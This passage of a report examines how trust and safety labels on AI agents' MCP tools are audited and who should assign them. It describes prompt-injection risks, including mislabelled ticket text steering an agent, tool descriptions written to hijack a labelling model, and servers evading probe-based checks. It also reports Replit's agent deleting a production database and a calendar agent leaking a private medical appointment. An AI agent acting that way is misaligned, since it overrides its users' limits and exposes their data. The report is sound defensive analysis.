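| Re-checking after updates | Differences between versions | New inputs, descriptions, annotations or answers | Labels that were wrong from the start |
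| Reviewing logs after an incident | Records of past runs | The source that let the harm in | Wrong labels that nobody has noticed yet |

These methods mostly examine what a tool does rather than who wrote the text it returns, so the support team's ticket search would probably pass every check except the last.

### Asking the same question in two directions

DCIChecker is the program behind the count of mismatched descriptions by Shi, Zhang and colleagues. It reads Python code without running it:

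1. It finds each tool in the source code and extracts its description.
2. It collects the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, following calls to the project's other functions up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model whether the description and the code are consistent.
4. It separately asks the model whether they are inconsistent.
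5. If the two answers agree, including on the type of mismatch, it accepts them. Otherwise it shows the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a final decision.

The second question is included because language models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed. To test the method, the researchers drew 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of them checked each tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 real mismatches.

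| Version of the method | Mismatches found | Share of flagged tools with a real mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" only | 93 of 197 (47%) | 96% |
| "Are they inconsistent?" only | 197 of 197 (100%) | 79% |
| Both questions, then arbitration | 192 of 197 (97%) | 96% |

The totals imply that in all 153 disagreements, the model accepted the tool under the first question and rejected it under the second. Arbitration settled 144 of these correctly, but it also caused all five of the full method's misses, because the second question alone had caught every mismatch.

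Other scanners found far fewer of the 197 mismatches. The researchers' own version of MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing descriptions with code, found 90. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield, which look for security risks in MCP servers, found 50 and 21. Bandit and Semgrep, which look for insecure code in general, found 34 and 5. Most of these scanners were built for a different purpose, so low scores here don't mean they do their intended job badly. The comparison also favours DCIChecker, since 192 of the 197 mismatches are in the sample only because DCIChecker had flagged them. Mismatches that only another scanner would catch had little chance of being included.

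A separate test used 280 mismatches that the researchers constructed, 40 of each type. DCIChecker found 263 of them, including all 40 undisclosed data leaks but only 26 of the 40 vague descriptions.

### Why 97% is too high

Half of the hand-checked sample consisted of flagged tools, but DCIChecker flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 tools it examined. The sample therefore heavily underrepresents unflagged tools, the group that contains all of DCIChecker's misses. The following correction is this report's own calculation.

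Of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, 5 had a mismatch. Applying that rate to all 15,123 unflagged tools gives:

- mismatches correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- mismatches missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- recall, the share of all mismatches that the method finds: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%
- share of all tools with a mismatch: (1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13%

So DCIChecker probably misses about one mismatch in six, not one in forty, and the true prevalence is nearer 13% than the reported 11%.

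Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged tools with a mismatch runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 120 to 870 tools. Recall could therefore be from 68% to 94%, and prevalence from 11.5% to 16%, even if the 96% accuracy of the flags is exact.

With the same weighting, the first question alone would find about 40% of mismatches. The second alone would still find nearly all of them, but it would flag about a third of all tools, and only 39% of those would have a real mismatch. Arbitration is therefore more useful in practice than the 400-tool sample suggests, because it spares people from checking thousands of false alarms.

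### Testing the instruments

Yao and colleagues had to check both whether their rule-based search program found the destructive tools and whether their language models classified tools correctly. Checking only the flagged tools would not have shown what the program missed, so two language models listed every tool in 40 randomly chosen repositories, and the researchers included any tool that either model found. The program had missed 83% of the destructive tools, often because developers had registered them through wrappers or generated them from tables, which the rules didn't recognise.

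Two models from different companies classified 366 tools without seeing each other's answers. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive, and a third model decided the rest. But two models can make the same mistake, so the researchers added two tests.

In the first, they used cases with known answers. They edited 20 real tools to change how the server asked for confirmation, left 4 unchanged, and wrote 30 artificial servers. Some edits were hard to spot, such as moving the code that skips confirmation into a helper function. Both models identified the type of confirmation correctly in all 54 cases.

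In the second test, two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 tools. On whether a tool was destructive, they agreed for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. All five disagreements were over reversible or harmless actions that the models had called destructive. The planted answers couldn't have exposed this bias because they tested only the type of confirmation. Planted errors are an easy way to measure misses, but only for the kinds of error that the auditor thinks to plant.

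### Running the tool

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an auditor can run a program without risk to real files or accounts. Running a program there can reveal behaviour that a code reader overlooks or can't analyse. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares code analysis with sandbox runs on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code analysis missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, while the sandbox runs detected all nine.

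Many real servers won't run in a sandbox, though. Of the 100 popular repositories that *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined, only 35 completed a basic test. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start, 6 failed during the tool calls and 9 were never attempted. Dedicated MCP servers did better, with 28 of 42 completing the test.

Whether a server starts also depends on its programming language. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to start 7,222 local servers. They succeeded with 86.3% of the Python servers and 72.7% of the Node servers (which run JavaScript), compared with 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. An audit limited to servers that start easily would therefore leave out most Go and Rust servers. Even when a server starts, many tools do nothing useful without a password, a particular file or a working account.

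Tan and colleagues compared the network access that tools' names and descriptions implied with the traffic they observed in 33 repositories:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network access declared | 5 | 14 |
| No network access declared | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories in the top right may still have correct declarations, since the test may not have triggered the network access. The 4 in the bottom left are more useful to an auditor. In one of them, a desktop configuration tool tried to contact an outside host although nothing in its metadata suggested network use. If such a tool had a closed-world annotation, that attempt would be a good reason to doubt the annotation. The 10 in the bottom right prove little, because a tool that didn't use the network in one test may still use it in another.

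For safety, the test also skipped tools whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing or deploying, so it can't check whether a "non-destructive" annotation on such a tool is right.

Huang and colleagues looked for a narrower fault, tools that read files outside their declared purpose. They planted a file of fake credentials outside the area that each tool should need, then made three calls:

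1. A malicious call without a sandbox had to return the fake credentials.
2. A harmless call inside the sandbox had to work normally.
3. The malicious call inside the sandbox had to fail to return them.

This test confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. In Anthropic's Git server, for example, a tool for adding files to a repository also accepted a file from outside it, and another tool returned that file's contents. The test's first two calls guard against false alarms by showing that the leak is real and that the tool doesn't need the extra access. But a language model helped decide which files each tool should need, so the result depends on that judgement.

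### Vetting before listing

A registry or app directory can refuse a tool until its labels are right. OpenAI requires developers to mark tools that create, update, delete, post or send. It also requires the open-world annotation on tools that deal with external systems or accounts, or that create public content. Rules like these can reduce disagreements about what an annotation means, such as whether sending a message is destructive.

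Stacklok (2026), which runs a registry of MCP servers, proposes a stricter check in which reviewers read a server's source code to confirm that its labels are right, for example that a read-only tool never writes to outside systems. The registry already verifies that a server's program was built from the expected source code, but that doesn't show whether the labels are right. Stacklok calls the source code review "the natural next step" in the main text of its post, but describes it in the questions at the end as something the registry has already done. It gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how well such a review would work.

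### After an update

Approval applies to the version someone reviewed, but servers keep changing. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the official MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to detect a change in what a tool does. The registry does keep versions of other server information, and those records show that 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier.

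Auditors can miss most changed descriptions if they re-check only the servers that change most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this approach on 89 days of registry records. Re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% once new servers were included. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, so there was little history to go on. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever its text changes, which is about 39 checks a day for roughly 19,000 servers, and regularly re-checking the whole registry. The study covers the registry's short description of each server, not the tools themselves.

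A re-check also needs current data. In the scanner that Bharti examined, 747 of 18,543 verdicts referred to text that was no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

Changes to a tool's inputs can matter more than changes to its description. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. The new version let the agent choose which command interpreter to use, so a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run. All old calls still worked, so a compatibility check would have found nothing wrong. The paper examined eight clients and scanners and found none that asked the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widened, though it couldn't determine this for two.

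They then counted how often different rules would have asked for new approval across 604 releases of 39 servers:

| When the rule asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the inputs or description | 2,004 |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 |
| The inputs may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| Old calls may stop working | 617 |

The last rule takes the least work to apply, but it checks for the wrong changes. It would have let through 412 updates that widened a tool's inputs without breaking old calls. At least 76 of these affected an input that controls something important, such as where the tool sends data.

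SchemaCaps also prompts the user again if a tool loses its read-only annotation or gains a destructive or open-world one. As written, the rule doesn't require a new prompt when a tool gains a read-only annotation or loses one of the other two, because the tool then appears to need less authority. For a host that skips prompts for read-only tools, gaining a read-only annotation is the more dangerous change, because it removes a prompt the user used to see.

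None of these rules detects a change in behaviour if the inputs and description stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect such changes from a tool's answers. When someone first approves a tool, ProbeID records its answers to up to 512 test inputs. Later it sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new answers with the record. If it sent the same inputs every time, a malicious server could learn to answer those correctly and change its answers to all others.

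ProbeID was tested on ten tools with altered behaviour. For eight of them, a check that required identical answers wrongly accepted the altered tool 15% of the time with 8 test inputs, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The other two always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered the change. When an agent used the altered tools, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks with wrong data from 15 to 9 out of 16.

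Chen and colleagues also followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and 7 gave different answers although their version numbers were fixed. Three were weather tools with new content, and three had new error messages after a reinstall brought in a different supporting library. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. A changed answer is a reason to recheck a label but doesn't prove that the label is wrong. ProbeID can't detect a tool that secretly copies the user's conversation to an outsider while still returning the expected answers. If a tool's label was already wrong when ProbeID made its record, the tool will keep passing.

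### After an incident

Logs show what an agent did in real use, including what it did with passwords and data that a sandbox lacks. In the GPT-Researcher case from Cai, Kim and Liu, the log recorded the agent's plan, the web pages it visited and its requests to the language model. These records were enough to rule out a manipulated web page and point to a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log didn't record individual function calls, so the analyst still had 1,518 places to check.

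Their tool Origin reduces the search by 64% to 94%, but only after a developer has labelled which functions read from or write to outside sources and which use the application's own memory. In GPT-Researcher, 353 of the 607 functions needed checking. So investigating a wrong label depends on another set of hand-made labels. A language model can draft these for the developer to review, which made the work 15% to 75% faster in the researchers' tests.

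It would help to log the trust label of every input to each consequential call an agent makes, even when the policy allows the call. An analyst investigating the leaked price list could then see that the system had marked Farid's ticket as trusted.

### How many tools to check

Checking every tool in a registry by hand would take too long, so auditors usually take a sample. If a share *p* of labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random draws include at least one wrong label is

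1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an auditor checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, the same formula shows that the error rate is probably below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. Similarly, the 54 correct answers in Yao and colleagues' planted test are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

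The 1% limit assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong label. If the auditor's method finds only 83% of errors, a sample of 300 with no errors found gives a limit of about 1.2%.

The 300 draws also have to be independent. Setting up a server takes most of the work, so checking 30 tools on each of ten servers would be quicker, but errors cluster by developer. If each developer gets all the labels right or all of them wrong, those 300 checks give only as much information as ten, and finding no errors would still be consistent with 26% of servers being wrong.

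Drawing tools at random from the whole registry avoids that problem, but the largest publishers then dominate the sample. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools, so about 135 of 300 draws would be its tools. Suppose 5% of publishers mislabel everything but supply only 0.2% of the tools. A sample of 300 tools has a 45% chance of including at least one of theirs. If the auditor instead draws 59 publishers and checks one tool from each, the chance is 95%. To estimate the error rate across all tools, the auditor has to weight each result by the number of tools the publisher supplies. If a check finds an error, the auditor should check that publisher's other tools next.

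A low average error rate still gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one wrong label. At an error rate of 1%, almost 1,000 of the 98,291 tools in the census would be wrongly labelled. An attacker can find them by running the same scanners as the auditor, or can publish a new tool and rewrite it until it passes.

A sample is therefore useful for judging a registry, but a company that wants to protect an agent should check every tool the agent can call. There are usually few enough to manage, and the company can begin with tools marked read-only and closed-world, since a host may run those without further checks. Some labels may still be wrong even if every tool passes. If an agent has 50 tools that all passed DCIChecker, and 2.5% of such tools have a mismatch, the chance that at least one of the 50 has one is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. The chance is lower if the tools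 come from only a few publishers, and many mismatches are harmless.

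## Who should assign the labels

The trusted label on the tickets in the support team's system came from a developer's annotation and a host maker's general rule. Nobody decided that the tickets themselves were trustworthy. Dana's company knew that customers write them, but it had no part in the labelling.

Whoever assigns a good label has to understand both the tool and the setting where people use it, and different people usually understand each. The table compares seven candidates. Its entries on incentives and costs are judgements about who gains and loses, not measurements.

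| Who assigns the label | Knowledge of the tool | Knowledge of the setting | Likely bias | Pays for a leak? | Can others check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool author | Best | Little | Too loose, to avoid prompts | Rarely | Yes, if the code is public |
| Host maker | Little | Little | Too loose, to keep the product pleasant | Partly, in reputation | Yes, because one rule covers every tool |
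| Deploying organisation | Some | Best | Mixed | Yes | Yes, by its own auditors |
| Data owner | Little | Knows the data | Too strict | Yes | Only by people who may see the data |
| Registry | Some, if it reads the code | None | Mixed | Rarely | Yes, if it publishes its findings |
| End user | Little | Knows the task | Too loose, to stop the prompts | Often | Rarely |
| Language model | Only what it reads | Only what someone tells it | Depends on its instructions | No | Yes, on tools with known answers |

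### Knowledge and incentives

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers or service providers assign the labels because they can see a tool's internal specifications. A PDF converter's developer, for example, knows whether the tool uploads each file to an outside service.

But tool authors can't know every setting where their tools will be used. Model Context Protocol points out that "external" might mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs. The same open-world annotation can therefore be right in one installation and wrong in another.

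Leaks and needless restrictions also affect tool authors differently from the people who use their tools. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of being untrusted. A company that would lose far more from a leak than from a needless restriction marks it untrusted. A tool author may lose as much when needless prompts drive users away as when a stranger's data leaks. That author marks a source untrusted only when the chance is above 50%, and so marks this one trusted. Both act sensibly given what they stand to lose, and neither is careless or dishonest.

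The deploying organisation is harmed by both kinds of error, so it has the strongest incentive to assign labels correctly. Even so, it will feel pressure to loosen labels that block useful work. Ji and colleagues tested their system on ordinary tasks and found two false alarms. In both, the system blocked the agent because it had read Wikipedia, which they had labelled as unchecked, before trying to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would let any editor steer the agent.

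People often know best which of their own data is confidential. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar tool's developer couldn't have known which events were sensitive.

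Doshi and colleagues use a rule that makes event details private to the people attending, so the user doesn't have to label each event. The invitation list also serves as the list of permitted readers. Data owners can supply labels this way without extra work, as long as they keep the invitation list accurate. Owners who label by hand may be too strict, because they bear the harm of a leak while someone else often benefits from the agent.

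End users are in a weaker position to assign labels and rarely do so, but Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 products they examined let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. A user who limits an agent to one project folder makes a decision about trust without needing to understand labels. GitHub's server has a similar option, a read-only mode that about 17% of its users turn on.

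Such boundaries tend to widen, because each "always allow" adds a permission and nothing removes it. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a boundary that was too wide. The configuration let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

### The dispute over MCP's hints

MCP's designers disagreed about how far clients should rely on tool authors. Justin Spahr-Summers questioned the value of a flag that a client can't trust, though he accepted that the information would be very useful if the client could trust it. The problem is worst for the annotations that save the most work. A client that skips a confirmation prompt because a tool is labeled read-only is relying on a label from the same server that the prompt was meant to guard against.

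According to Model Context Protocol, Basil Hosmer went further and wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title, and especially annotations that describe what the tool does. A server would then gain nothing from false annotations. But clients would also ignore accurate annotations from unfamiliar servers, which for most users means most servers.

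Treating every annotation as a hint is a compromise that covers two situations. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base its policies on their annotations. Annotations from a server someone found on the internet are informative at best. Most clients don't distinguish between the two, which is the compromise's weakness.

A client could also let anyone make a label stricter but let only trusted servers loosen it. A malicious server's false labels could then do little more than slow the agent down. This would add nothing for the four existing annotations if the client applies MCP's defaults, which already treat a tool as risky. It would help with labels on returned data, because the client could act on an untrusted server's warning that a result is private.

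Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels of that kind, based on gaps their companies found when running MCP in production. Under their trust and sensitivity proposal, a server could mark the data it returns as private or sensitive, and the marks would stay with the session. A host could then refuse to send private data to an open-world tool. GitHub's server already attaches its own labels, and a standard would let any client use them.

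Model Context Protocol reports that the proposal is still a draft. A Tool Annotations Interest Group is discussing it along with several other proposals, but the group can only make recommendations, so any change to the standard has to go through a separate process. The group hasn't yet decided whether responses should carry annotations.

The proposal would give servers a better way to express labels, but servers would still declare those labels themselves. A server that deliberately misdescribes its tools could mislabel its data just as easily.

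Model Context Protocol suggests asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation must be true to be useful, the software that controls access or runs the tools should guarantee it. By this test, an integrity label should not be a hint, since a single wrong "trusted" label was enough to leak the price list. A host can reasonably use an unknown server's annotation to decide how to word a prompt, but it needs better grounds for labeling that server's data trusted.

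Doshi and colleagues would instead require every MCP tool to carry labels stating its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is verified. They expect that companies can trust these labels on tools built in-house. For an open market, they suggest restricting agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

Their scheme also allows the answer "unsure", which can trigger a question to the user. Without that option, an author who has to choose between "public" and "private" may guess, and nobody can tell a guess from a considered answer. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their design and found that it blocks the unsafe flows they specified. The model takes the labels as given, so this result supports the enforcement but doesn't show that compulsory labels are accurate.

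### Language models as labellers

A language model can label hundreds of tools in the time a person needs to label a few. In *MCP Colors*, Kellogg (2025) describes putting about 200 tools from work in a spreadsheet and having a model label them while he concentrated on writing precise criteria. A tool is red if it brings in untrusted content and blue if it can take a critical action. An agent may have red tools or blue tools, but not both.

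The written criteria are the most useful part of this method. They work like a small classification guide, which Kellogg can apply to new tools and others can dispute. They need care, as his example of emailing the chief executive shows. The email leaks nothing, because the chief executive is allowed to read the information, and it changes almost nothing. Kellogg still counts it as critical because a wrong email could be very embarrassing, but another company might reasonably disagree.

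A colleague of Kellogg's suggested grading each colour from 1 to 5 and letting users set their own thresholds. This would separate how risky a tool is from how much risk a user will accept. Kellogg doesn't report how many of the model's colours were wrong.

Ji and colleagues did compare a model with people. Their system, SEAgent, enforces rules based on five attributes of each tool: what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is private and whether its output is trusted. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators separately labelled 80 tools from the same descriptions. Ji and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

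κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that match, and pₑ is the share that would match if each side kept its overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. If two labellers each call 80% of tools trusted, they agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

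The overall kappa was very high, at 0.9456. By attribute, it was 1.00 for what the tool acts on, 0.92 for integrity, 0.89 for the kind of action, 0.87 for privacy and 0.77 for sensitivity. These average 0.89, so the overall figure probably comes from pooling all the labels. Pooling raises kappa by making chance matches rarer, because a label such as "trusted" can never match one such as "read". Sensitivity had the lowest value, and it decides whether several of SEAgent's rules apply.

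### Why agreement hides the direction of errors

Ji and colleagues single out a tool that opens web pages. The annotators rated it moderately sensitive because it could lead a user to a phishing site, while o1 rated it low. One of SEAgent's rules stops unchecked outside text from triggering a tool that writes or executes something, but only if the tool's sensitivity is moderate or high, so a low rating exempts the tool. The annotators also rated a household robot's movement tool moderate while o1 rated it high, but the rule treated those two ratings the same way.

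Kappa can't distinguish a dangerous disagreement from a harmless one, because it stays the same if the two labellers swap places. Suppose people mark 50 of 100 tools as trusted, and their labels are correct. Two models each disagree with them on five tools:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted tools marked trusted | 5 | 0 |
| Trusted tools marked untrusted | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
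| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Model A has created five openings for an attacker, and Model B has created only needless restrictions.

In SEAgent's case, o1 mostly chose the stricter label, which is reassuring. The published labels for 74 of the other 79 tools contain 12 disagreements about sensitivity, privacy or integrity, and o1 was stricter in 11 of them, so the web page tool was an exception. This may be because o1's instructions told it to be cautious about calling any output trusted. A model with different instructions might tend to choose the less strict label.

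Ji and colleagues treated the human labels as correct wherever they differed from o1's, but some of those human labels are doubtful. For a tool that reads a shared calendar, the annotators marked the output as personal but the sensitivity as low. O1 marked the sensitivity as high, following the criteria it was given for reading a user's private data.

The annotators and o1 can also agree on a wrong label, because they read the same descriptions. If a description said that a PDF converter worked locally when it really uploaded the file, both would probably choose the same wrong label, and kappa would go up. This is a realistic worry, since Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that about 11% of tool descriptions didn't match the code. A dishonest tool author could also write a description containing instructions for the model that labels it. Wang and colleagues warn that text that hijacks an agent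 may also hijack a model set to guard it. SEAgent's design excludes this attack by assuming that tools come from a trusted supplier.

### A test with known answers

Cai and colleagues, who built Origin, tested a model labeller on 2,719 functions in five agent applications. The model had access to the code and had to decide whether each function used an external source, such as a web page, or an internal one, such as the application's memory. These aren't trust labels, but missing an external source would be similar to marking a stranger's text as trusted.

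The model left 504 functions undecided. Among those it decided, it missed no external sources and wrongly marked 4.2% of the non-external functions as external. The counts in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from these rates and the researchers' reference labels.

| Application | Functions | Undecided | External functions identified | Functions wrongly marked external |
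|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 353 | 14% | 25 of 35 | 11 |
| Quivr | 127 | 30% | 1 of 7 | 4 |
| aider | 640 | 16% | 38 of 51 | 45 |
| MetaGPT | 1,164 | 21% | 38 of 84 | 17 |
| SWE-agent | 435 | 17% | 10 of 17 | 11 |
| Total | 2,719 | 19% | 112 of 194 | 88 |

About 88 of the 200 external labels (44%) were wrong, despite a false-alarm rate of only 4.2%, because few functions use external sources. In aider, a coding assistant, the model labeled a function external because it checks online for a newer version of the program. The researchers wanted only sources that supply information for the user's task, so a reviewer would have to remove that label.

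The undecided functions matter more for security. They contain about 82 of the 194 external functions, so a team that left them unlabelled would miss roughly 42% of the external sources, even though the model's reported miss rate is zero. A function the model left undecided was about three times as likely to be external as one it labelled. The model was right to leave functions undecided where the evidence was thin, but this helps only if someone follows up on them.

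Four participants each labelled one set of functions by hand and reviewed the model's reports on another, with ten minutes for each set. Their accuracy by hand ranged from 38.5% to 91.7%, and all four scored at least 88.9% with the reports. The participant with the lowest score by hand gained the most. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but the size of the differences suggests that human review of a model's draft is more accurate than hurried manual labelling.

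Models seem less reliable when they also have to write the rules. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose model-written rules covered only 71% of the constraints they should have.

Reading code doesn't show how a company has set up a tool. IBM Research describes a method that infers labels from an agent's source code and deployment configuration, then checks them by watching network traffic and file changes. The configuration might show that a search tool points to a public website rather than an internal one. But even this method might not show that customers write the text in a company's own ticket database. IBM's description gives no error rates.

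### Defaults as a form of assignment

A tool that nobody labels gets the default trust label, so whoever chose the default has in effect labeled thousands of tools without looking at any of them.

Yao and colleagues used their pairing of tools and hosts to compare several defaults. The table shows their results for 25 applications, for destructive tools and for harmless tools that their search program had flagged.

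| Default | Destructive tools: runs without approval | Destructive tools: server refuses | Harmless flagged tools: user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on questions from servers | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person has answered it | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

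The percentages are shares of tool–application pairs, so they don't show how many prompts a user would see in a day. The third default would remove most of the unapproved destructive calls, but users would also have to answer questions about most harmless tools of this kind. If they stopped reading the questions, some of the gain would disappear. The fourth default is safe but would make many tools unusable. Most hosts don't pass on servers' questions, and a server can't tell whether the host has already asked the user.

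Under a strict default, whoever answers the prompts assigns the labels. This is usually the end user, who is one of the weaker candidates. A deploying organisation can take over much of this work. Suppose a company uses 40 harmless tools of the kind in the last column. The strict default would repeatedly prompt users about roughly 33 of them. If someone at the company reviews those 33 once and records which are safe, the prompts for them stop, and the company doesn't have to rely on the tool authors' annotations.

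### Dividing the work

A company could copy the government's division of classification work by letting only a few people mark a source as trusted, writing down the criteria, and having someone outside the team check samples. Employees could still make any label stricter without approval.

Concentrating decisions makes them easier to find and correct, but it also gives each mistake a wider effect, as outdated classification guides show. Separate oversight hasn't prevented errors in government, but it has made some of them visible, and most users of agent tools lack even that visibility today.

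For agents, the work divides into three parts. The tool's author states what it does. Someone else, such as a registry or a security team, checks that statement against the code. The deploying organisation then decides which people and sources it trusts.

The main argument for this division is that each party answers only questions it can answer. It also adds a check on the party with the most reason to choose loose labels. If 10% of authors' statements were wrong and the checker found 83% of the errors, as DCIChecker probably does for tool descriptions, 1.7% of the statements would still be wrong. The organisation can also change whom it trusts without asking the author for a new version.

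The best evidence against dividing the work comes from confirmation prompts, where servers and hosts already share responsibility. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But most hosts don't gate these calls by default, and toolkits for building agents leave confirmation to the developers who use them. Because each party can reasonably expect another to ask for confirmation, destructive tools often run without it.

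Information can also get lost between parties, as it did between the developer of the ticket search and the host. Many people who use agents have no security team, so for them the deploying organisation and the end user are the same person.

Both problems are easier to avoid if developers report facts about the data and let others decide whether to trust it. The developer of the ticket search could have stated that customers write the body of each ticket and that the company's software writes the number and status. A checker could confirm most of that from the code and the database. Dana's company would then have had to decide only whether customers may steer its agent. Until it did, the host could have treated the ticket bodies as untrusted.
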